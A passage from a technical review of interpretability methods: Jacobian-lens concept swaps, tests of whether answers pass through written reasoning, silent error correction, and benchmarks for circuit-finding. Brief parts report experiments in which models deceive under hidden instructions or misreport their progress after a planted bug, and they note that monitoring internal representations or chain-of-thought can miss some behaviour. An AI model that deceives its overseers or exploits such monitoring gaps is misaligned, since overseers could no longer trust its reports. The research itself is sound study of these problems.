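To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that comes before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

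The averaging matters because an activation has different effects in different texts. In the Dallas prompt, strengthening "Texas" raises the score for "Austin". In a text about oil or football, it would raise the scores for other words. "Texas" itself becomes more likely in all of these cases, so the average should mostly keep that effect.

The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts make sense only from about 38% of the way through the layers, and shortly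 before the last layer they switch to the next output word.

### Exchanging one concept for another

One of the test prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers exchange "spider" for "ant" and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the two words, the altered activation is

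$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the two weights $c$ with which the vectors best reproduce $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If "spider" has weight 5 and "ant" has weight 1, the swap gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 5. Swapping the weights at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the vector for the middle term moved the expected new answer into first place in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the vector for "ant" worked only because it overlaps with the vector for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle term took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

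These results add to the evidence for mediated routes in large models and cover more prompts than the swaps Lindsey and colleagues made by hand. They don't measure direct routes, although a direct route from "spins webs" to "8" could explain some of the trials in which the swap failed.

### Closing the way back into the J-space

A successful swap doesn't show that later layers use only the J-lens vector, because a model can represent spiders in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each middle term without the lens, by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the term through different clues and subtracting the average for all terms. They split the result into its J-space component, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the predicted answer on 90 two-hop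 prompts.

| Part exchanged | Predicted new answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, as before | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

The 28% success rate for swapping the remainder could reflect a route that bypasses the J-space, or the changed remainder could cause a later layer to write the new concept into the J-space, from which still later layers would read it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from the unaltered run at every layer and position, and the success rate fell to 6%.

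The clamped swap measures a natural direct effect, with the remainder as the input and the J-space coordinates as the mediator. The new answer should almost never rank first in the unaltered run, so the total effect averages about 28 percentage points and the direct effect about 6. The other 22 points disappear when the clamp prevents the remainder from acting through the J-space. Without the clamp, a researcher would have counted all 28 points as evidence for a separate route.

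However, the clamp keeps the original concept in the J-space, where it continues to favour the original answer. The remainder has to overcome that influence to put a new answer in first place, so a modest direct effect would not change the success rate. Comparing the two answers' scores would reveal such an effect. The clamp may also miss some of the mediated effect, because it covers only the concept's name and the words that make up its J-space component, and the concept could return through a related word.

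The 6% is also direct in an unusual sense, because it concerns the path from one internal representation of "Texas" to the answer. The direct route in the Dallas prompt starts from "Dallas" and would have to bypass the remainder as well.

### When the lens misses the concept

Whether a swap succeeds depends heavily on the kind of concept. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts about different properties of one subject. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did.

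Swaps tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may process small numbers by a direct route that doesn't use a nameable concept, or it may represent such a concept along a direction that differs from the J-lens vector for the number. Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open, so a failed swap alone is poor evidence for a direct route.

Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem, since the lens has one vector per token. It has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", for example, and when a prompt asks for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the first fragments of two composers' names doesn't change the answer. The researchers built a second tool for such cases, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations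 at that point. They then adjusted the averages to pick out what distinguishes each word from the others. Swapping the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

This tool could help with Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task, where single-token decoders may have missed the director's name. However, it sometimes shows the final answer too early, as does the tuned lens, another decoder fitted to a model's output.

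A single question can also contain steps of both kinds. For "(4+17)*2+7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, and replacing 42 with 63 made it 70, so the model applied the right remaining steps to each value. It also represented the multiplication as "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" gave 70 as well. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to perform the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result into it. In an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the answer came from the parts of the activations that these vectors left out.

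### The same information in different tasks

To compare tasks directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in a language the text never names, such as Spanish, followed by one of several instructions. In each case they swapped "Spanish" for another language. In a second experiment, the model read a passage with line breaks at a regular width and had to continue it, state the line length in characters, or give the first letter of that number. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties.

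| Information | Task | Concept readable in the J-space | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8 passages) | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| | Name an author, a greeting or a currency | Yes | Yes |
| | Continue the passage | Yes | Mostly not |
| | Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Mostly not |
| Line length (11 passages) | State the number | Yes | Yes |
| | Give the number's first letter | Yes | Yes |
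| | Continue with suitable line breaks | Almost never | No |

When "French" replaced "Spanish", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez and the franc instead of the peseta, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In one of the line-length passages, the model's stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but its line breaks did not move.

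The two experiments have different weaknesses. In the line-length passages, the number was hardly present in the J-space while the model continued the text, so there was almost nothing to swap, and the swap could hardly have moved the line breaks. The evidence in that experiment is therefore the number's near absence rather than the failed swap. In the language passages, "Spanish" was present and the swap did replace it, but the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The passage still contained Spanish words, from which the model could have identified the language again when it continued the text.

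In both cases the model must still use the information somehow, since it can't place line breaks well without tracking length. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that language models are known to keep a running count of the characters in a line. The route from the text to the line break therefore bypasses a count that the model could state, but passes through a count in another format. Continuing a Spanish passage probably works similarly, through features of Spanish grammar and vocabulary that don't represent the name of the language.

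An experiment based on a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache avoids some of these difficulties. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model descriptions such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. They then removed the J-lens vector for "France" from the earlier part of the range of layers where the lens works. The model could still name France when asked for the country described, but when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. Since the intervention affected the second task, the unchanged result on the first can't be due to a vector that the model never uses. Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

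### Suppressing the whole J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. To avoid simply blocking the answer, they kept the vectors for any word among the ten most likely outputs in a normal run. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero when they removed vectors over the widest range. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

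Five of the fourteen tasks tested on Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected even by the widest removal: answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, Sonnet 4.5's score dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. These were two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, a letter-shifting cipher, translation, summaries and sonnets.

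The last two tasks used the same grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate values that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space. If so, a model that answers these problems without writing out steps usually relies on intermediate concepts rather than going directly from question to answer.

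They describe the spared tasks as ones that a model can solve by shallow classification, comparison or recall of facts. But performance on trivia questions suffered, even though many of them also ask for a single fact. The spared tasks also let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while the others require it to produce something new. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that promote words, so removing them may hurt the production of words in general, including words that the model was preparing for later in the answer and that the exemption didn't cover. A trivia test with multiple-choice answers would help distinguish these explanations.

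### Automatic from the start, or through practice?

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this independence could define automatic processing in language models. They draw on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares a few selected contents among many specialised processes and handles routine work without sharing it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, accept the parallel and see the line-length result as a neat example of information moving from an automatic to an accessible form when a task requires it.

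They are more cautious about other parts of the comparison. The theory predicts that contents enter the workspace all at once or not at all, and in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two countries' input vectors. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the depth they matched one country or the other. That measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the boundary at this depth is probably a real feature of the model. The J-space also had room for only about six unrelated words from a list, which could lead training to keep routine work out of it. This is speculation, since no experiment has varied how crowded the J-space is during training.

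Dehaene and Naccache also report a preliminary test modelled on conditioning experiments. The model received word sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Suppressing the J-space impaired the prediction when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The model may need only a simple association for an adjacent pair, but have to hold "violin" in a usable form for a distant one. The longer gap may also simply make the task harder, and any damage tends to impair performance more on harder tasks.

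The swap experiments don't show that "automatic" tasks are automatic in the way habits are. They compare different tasks in a trained model, so, like a single devaluation test, they can't show whether practice made a task automatic. The line-length count may never have been in the J-space during training. Predicting ordinary text rewards a model for breaking lines in the right place, but hardly ever for stating their length, so the model could easily have learned to use the count before learning to report it.

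Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with the finished assistant made from it, but this comparison doesn't fill the gap. The J-space already existed in the base model, and they don't know when it formed. Further training mainly changed the J-space by adding the assistant's reactions. For example, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, words such as "unsafe" appeared in the finished model's J-space while it was still reading the message, but not in the base model's. Gurnee and colleagues mention only as a possibility that a much-practised behaviour might leave the J-space, when they warn that monitoring the J-space could miss such behaviour.

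To test the idea, a researcher could repeat the swaps on successive training snapshots, recomputing the lens for each one. People outside Anthropic could do this, since Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and the lens outperformed the logit lens with as few as ten passages of text. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, as reported in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

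In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, training made a behaviour depend on reportable concepts, the reverse of habit formation. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it on tasks without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent had planted a fake software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in its J-space. When the researchers removed 176 such words from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25.

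The result was weaker in a second test, in which the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 ethical words raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48. About three quarters of the difference between the two models remained, so most of the improvement from training either depends on other words or doesn't pass through the J-space.

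## Whether answers pass through the written reasoning

When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers "Austin", a researcher can read that step, change it to "Dallas is in California", and let the model finish. If the model then answers "Sacramento", the written step affected the answer. If it still answers "Austin", it either reached the answer another way or corrected the error without writing the correction down.

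These tests measure only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. An answer can depend on reasoning that omits something else that influenced it, so the tests can't establish whether the text is an honest account of the model's reasons.

### The text as a mediator

If $Q$ is the question, $T$ the written text and $A$ the answer, the causal graph contains two routes:

$$Q \to T \to A \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \to A$$

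The second route exists because the question stays in the model's context, so the model can still attend to it while producing the answer. This route skips the written reasoning, but it may still pass through a representation of "Texas" inside the network.

Text is easier to manipulate than an internal representation, because the researcher can see and replace every word. Let $M(a)$ now be the text that the model writes for question $a$, and let $Y(a, m)$ be its answer when the question is $a$ and the text is $m$. The usual tests compare the ordinary answer, $Y(a, M(a))$, with one of the following:

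| Test | New run | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | $Y(a, \text{first part of } M(a))$ | The model needed the missing part |
| Insert an error | $Y(a, M(a) \text{ with a wrong step})$ | The altered step affects the answer |
| Replace the text with dots | $Y(a, \text{"..."})$ | The model needed some of the text |
| Use the text from another question | $Y(a, M(b))$ | A natural indirect effect, through the text |
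| Keep the text, change the question | $Y(b, M(a))$ | A natural direct effect, past the text |

The first three tests measure how much damaging the model's written reasoning affects its answer, so they don't detect the reasoning's contribution when the other route can produce "Austin" by itself.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning by cutting it short, corrupting it, or replacing it with dots. Paul and colleagues (2024) used edits to the reasoning for a mediation analysis. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used the same kind of analysis to measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning.

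Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring an option the model had not chosen, such as a remark that a Stanford professor preferred it. To test the hint's direct effect on the answer, they combined the hinted question with the reasoning the model had written without the hint. To test its indirect effect through the written reasoning, they combined the original question with the reasoning written under the hint. They measured each effect as the change in the hinted option's probability.

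How much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning depends on how the prompt presents the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when a metadata tag stated the answer, and generally smaller when black squares marked the right options in worked examples and then the hinted option in the question.

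However, the models sometimes named an option in the text. Copying that option would produce an indirect effect even if the earlier reasoning had no effect on the answer, just as an activation patch can carry "Sacramento" instead of "California". Cutting the text off before it names an option would avoid this problem. The direct effect is also less impressive than it sounds, because picking up a hinted option from the prompt is much easier than working out "Austin" from "Dallas".

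The two routes can also have opposite effects. In Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the text the model wrote under the hint made the hinted option less likely.

### Different routes, shared facts

A model that ignores its written reasoning may still use the intermediate step internally. Zaman and Srivastava also used a method that adjusts a model's weights until it unlearns one written step, then has it answer without writing any reasoning. They applied this to cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of these cases. Answering without written reasoning therefore seems to depend on some of the same knowledge as answering with it, although unlearning a step may also damage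 related knowledge.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside the network. It identifies features that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly, and reports that they affect the answer similarly in both modes. When the model reasoned in writing, these shared features had on average 88% of the effect of all the features behind its direct answers.

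### Reading the question and the text at once

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about invented creatures to trace where Llama-2 7B gets each word of its written reasoning. In one puzzle, they told the model that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses and that tumpuses are bright, then asked whether Max is bright. The model wrote out the chain, including the middle step "Max is a tumpus".

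The researchers first found the attention heads whose output, decoded with the unembedding matrix, gave the next word. All were in the second half of the network. They then traced the positions from which these heads had read the word. Some heads read it from the model's own text, some from the question, and some from worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same word played a different role. More of the heads read from the model's own text when it drew a conclusion, such as that Max is a tumpus, while they read from the question when it only had to repeat a given fact.

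*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes this as a model solving the problem by a shortcut while also following the steps. The experiment supports a weaker claim. A head that copies "bright" from the question supplies a likely next word without determining whether Max is bright. Dutta and colleagues also traced these pathways without switching any off, because other heads tend to take over when one fails. Their results therefore show that parallel pathways exist, but not how much each contributes to the final answer.

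Pan and colleagues describe other heads that more clearly rely on the text. For example, in a counting task, an "iteration head" attends to "Step 4" in order to write "Step 5".

A written step provides more than its words, because the activations at the words' positions can also draw on the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports copying these activations from a written solution into a run where the model answered the same GSM8K problem directly. The model could then answer correctly even when the written solution was wrong.

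Part of the effect may come from prompting the model to reason, since activations from verbs and names led to a correct new chain of steps more often than activations from mathematical symbols did. Still, the result shows that a route can pass through the text's positions without depending on the words there. A test that replaces the text changes both the words and the activations, so it can't show which the model was using.

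### Easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu tested whether the influence of written reasoning on a model's answer depends on how difficult the task is for the model. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For GSM8K maths problems, they changed a number or an operation in the step. For MMLU multiple-choice questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted misleading statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

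The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the task in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama gave wrong answers more often on tasks that were harder for them. The pattern also holds for Gemma when the type of edit stays the same. The same five kinds of misleading statement caused errors 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH than on MMLU. Within MMLU, the rate of these errors ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

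DeepSeek's model, which was trained to check its own reasoning, was harder to mislead. For this model, the altered steps came after the main block of reasoning. If the model could still read that block, it had an unaltered version of the steps.

Jia and Mu also compared both kinds of edit on an easy and a hard arithmetic task, again with Gemma:

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BBH |
|---|---|---|
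| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They fitted a regression to all of Gemma's results and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and less than 1% to the type of edit. But in this table, the effect of difficulty depends heavily on the edit. Moving to the harder task adds 61 percentage points for changed numbers and only 12 for misleading statements. On BBH's logic and counting tasks, changed numbers caused slightly fewer errors than misleading statements did. An edit seems to matter most when it alters something the next step has to use.

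The gap between tasks is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Two people checked a random sample of the results and attributed errors to the altered step in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They did so in 15% of MMLU cases and 0% of GSM8K cases, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

Hard questions that a model answers correctly tend to be near the limit of its ability, where any disturbance might cause a mistake. But the model reused words from the inserted material more often when it answered incorrectly than when it ignored the edit, which suggests that the content of the edit mattered.

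Some reasoning steps affect the answer more than others. Errors in the first quarter of the text led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, partly because early errors have more later steps to affect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores the causal effect of individual steps in mathematical reasoning and concludes that only a small subset influences the answer. The paper describes its method as approximate, and the method may miss some causal pathways.

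### Another route or a silent correction

If a model still answers correctly after a step in its written reasoning is corrupted, it may never have needed that step. It may also have read the step, detected the error and corrected for it. In that case, the answer may depend on the written reasoning in every ordinary run, with the model using another route only when it detects an error.

Jia and Mu's design adds a third possibility, that the answer bypasses the altered step but still passes through the text. Gemma kept the right answer in about 96% of GSM8K cases, but it continued to write after the altered step, so it could have written the correct number in the next sentence and used that.

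An AI judge sorted the surviving answers into those that ignored the error and those that corrected it in writing. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. Better instructions would not enable the judge to detect silent corrections, because the model does not write them down.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied silent corrections in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by inserting an arithmetic error, such as $3 + 4 = 6$, early in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, then gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B did this in 20% of problems and more often corrected the error in writing.

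The models might have remembered the answers or solved the problems again while writing the final answer. To test for memory, Phan and colleagues created new problems that were not public, and the models still recovered. To test whether the models had started again from the question, the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. The models still gave right answers, so a direct route from the question to the answer, bypassing the written reasoning, can't explain all of the recoveries.

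The corrupted text can still contain correct numbers from the question, so the model may have redone the calculation from those without recognising the error. The recovery rates with the question visible and hidden also need comparing, because any difference would show how many recoveries depended on seeing the question.

Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that distinguished right answers after corrupted reasoning from right answers after sound reasoning. The logit lens mapped this direction to words such as "Wait" and "wrongly". Adding it made the models better at finding errors, and subtracting it made them worse. These results suggest that the models detect the error, but not that detecting it produces the right answer. A stronger test would be to subtract the direction while the model writes its final answer and check whether it then gives the wrong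 answer that the corrupted reasoning supports.

Silent correction seems to be rare when nobody edits the reasoning. In ordinary runs on GSM8K, wrong reasoning preceded a right answer in less than 2% of problems for every model that Phan and colleagues tested. But wrong reasoning was itself uncommon, and for the smallest R1 model, about one in nine instances of it preceded a right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silent corrections in a search of unedited reasoning, except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

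A single score can hide the difference between these explanations. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) defines an index from the drops that interventions cause at the positions of the text ($\Delta_{\text{text}}$) and at control positions ($\Delta_{\text{control}}$). Apart from safeguards against small or negative values, it is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{text}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

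and the bypass score is $1 - \text{CMI}$. Drops of 0.4 and 0.1 give an index of 0.6 and a bypass score of 0.4. If both drops are close to zero, the index is set to 0 and the bypass score is 1. But redundant routes would also give drops close to zero, and so would a model that silently repairs the damage.

### A design that separates them

Testing the same questions under four conditions would narrow down the explanation:

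| Question | Text | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Filler of the same length | A route past the words can produce the answer |
| Hidden | Correct, but cut before the answer | The text can carry the answer |
| Hidden | One wrong step | The model can recover from what is in the text |
| Visible | One wrong step | Any of these may have happened |

The model would have to answer immediately, since otherwise it could write new reasoning steps. If it fails when filler replaces the written reasoning but succeeds when the reasoning contains a wrong step, it must have used something in the text. If it succeeds with filler but fails whenever the question is hidden, a direct route from the question to the answer is the better explanation. The filler needs to be as long as the text it replaces because extra positions give the model more room to compute, whatever words they contain.

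Some models will succeed under all four conditions, which shows that several routes are available but not which one normally produces the answer. For these models, a researcher could vary how noticeable the error is. A route that ignores the text should work equally well with obvious and subtle errors, while silent correction should fail more often with subtle ones.

Jia and Mu similarly changed numbers by small and large amounts. The share of wrong answers varied by at most 4 percentage points within each task. The GSM8K result is consistent with a route that ignores the altered step, but the model made so few errors on that task that a difference would have been hard to detect.

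## How far the methods can be trusted

When a model gives the right answer after someone corrupts its written reasoning, it may have ignored the error or corrected it without saying so. Methods that examine activations are similarly ambiguous, because different routes can produce the same measurement. We can compare these methods on three hypothetical networks that all complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The mediated network has only a route through "Texas". The direct network has only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, although it still represents "Texas" to answer other questions. The two-route network has both routes, and either could produce the answer alone.

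All of these networks output "Austin", and a probe or the logit lens would find "Texas" in every one, so distinguishing them takes interventions. Swapping "Texas" for "California" changes the mediated network's output to "Sacramento" and leaves the direct network's at "Austin". Changing Dallas to Oakland while holding "Texas" fixed leaves the mediated network's output at "Austin" and changes the direct network's to "Sacramento". In the two-route network, each intervention makes one route favour "Sacramento" while the other still favours "Austin", so the top answer depends on their relative strength. A researcher needs both interventions, and the logits of both cities, to recognise the two-route network.

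In the table, a false positive is a result that suggests a mediated route when the answer doesn't depend on one. A false negative misses a mediated route, so the network appears to have used a direct one.

| Method | What it detects | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Right answers that the model is unlikely to have memorised | A direct link that also works for unseen pairs | A famous pair that looks memorised, although the model goes through "Texas" |
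| Probes | Whether a simple rule can read the state from an activation | The state is readable, but later layers ignore it | The network stores the state in a form the probe can't fit |
| Logit lens | Whether an activation already favours the word "Texas" | The word is readable, but later layers ignore it | Early layers, and names of several tokens |
| Activation patching | Whether the contents of one site affect the answer | The site already holds "Sacramento" | A second copy of the state, or a backup part, preserves the answer |
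| Path patching | Whether an effect travels along chosen connections | The connection carries a finished answer | The state travels along connections nobody chose |
| Attribution graphs | Estimated links between labelled features on one prompt | The substitute model uses a step that the original doesn't | "Texas" is in the correction terms or moves through attention |
| Subspace swaps | Whether changing a chosen direction changes the answer | A trained direction activates a route that is normally inactive | The direction covers only part of the state's representation |

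### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the true causal pathway in a pretrained model, so a researcher can't check whether a method has found it. One solution is to build the network from a known algorithm, as the compiler Tracr does by turning short programs into transformer weights. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in such a network are zero, so a method that works there may fail on an ordinary model.

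Gupta and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train networks that follow a known circuit. They assigned each step of the circuit to a part of the network. During training they swapped that part's activation between inputs and penalised the network if its output differed from the circuit's prediction. A network can pass all these swaps while its unassigned parts also affect the output, which amounts to an unplanned side route. To remove such routes, they added a second penalty, the strictness loss:

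$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ set to its value on } s\big)$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are two inputs, $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, and $V$ is a part outside the circuit. Parts outside the circuit often had large effects without this penalty, but their effects were small with it. The published collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

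On 16 of these networks, ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections matter, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had found by hand showed no significant difference between the two. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

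Integrated gradients can give credit to routes that ordinary gradients miss. Let $y = \min(1, x + m)$, where the direct route $x$ and the mediated route $m$ both go from 0 to 1. When both equal 1, a small change in either has no effect on $y$, so the gradients are zero and neither route gets any credit. Integrated gradients average the gradient as both routes go from 0 to 1 together. The output rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each route gets a credit of 0.5. These credits add up to the total effect, but they don't show that either route could produce the full output alone.

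Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scored more methods on a network with a known circuit for the task in which Mary and John visit a store. The score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. They also tested ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, by measuring how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $N$:

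$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the two candidate answers, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part patched. A perfect circuit has $f = 1$. The second column gives the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of different sizes.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
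| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, gradients integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching each connection reproduced GPT-2's behaviour best but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. The contrast may be partly chance, because the columns come from different networks and the first is based on only one. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. The deeper limitation they point out is that it tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that matter only together, as happens with redundant routes.

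The second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable. For multiple-choice science questions, directions trained on swaps located the position of the right answer well. At the best layer, Gemma-2 2B responded as predicted to 88% of swaps and Llama-3.1 8B to 84%. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, the best of four methods reached only 44% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Either the methods missed the carry or the models add in some other way, much as the multiplication network didn't follow the written steps. Without a known circuit, the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

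None of these benchmarks sets out to plant a direct route beside a mediated one for the same answer. The strictness loss trains side routes away. The missing test would keep one on purpose. Let $x$ be $+1$ for Dallas and $-1$ for Oakland, let $m$ be $+1$ for Texas and $-1$ for California, and train a network so that Austin's lead over Sacramento is

$$y = w\,m + (1 - w)\,x$$

Researchers would know the parts for $m$ and $x$, and the strictness loss would still apply to all the others. With $w = 0.7$, swapping only the state should change the lead from 1 to $-0.4$, and swapping only the city should change it to 0.4. Researchers could then compare each method's estimate with the true shares. They could test for false positives using networks that still represent the state but have $w = 0$, and for false negatives using networks with $w = 1$. Harder versions could include a second copy of the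 state, a backup that acts only after damage, or two routes that are each sufficient.

### A decoder that skips to the answer

The tuned lens adds a correction to the logit lens at each layer, fitted so that every reading matches the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the model's answer, and therefore worse at showing the steps that lead to that answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onward. A researcher using only the tuned lens could conclude that the model went straight to the answer, even though the Jacobian lens found "Mars" in the same activations. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red", but it showed only fragments such as "valea" until about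 58% of the way through the layers.

The tuned lens predicts the network's output better than the logit lens, but in roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of this advantage came from a constant that it adds regardless of the input. An answer the tuned lens gives at an early layer may therefore reflect what kind of word usually comes next and have little to do with what the network has computed.

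Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but the tuned lens also recovered the fewest middle terms overall on six larger sets of prompts. It recovered almost none on two sets where they took the reading at a full stop or a line break, because the next token there reveals little about the content. They then removed the direction that each lens assigned to the middle term. On two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. Two lenses that display the same word may therefore have found directions that differ in how much they affect the output.

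### When other parts make up for a loss

Removing part of a network to see whether the answer changes works best if the rest of the network works as before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups.

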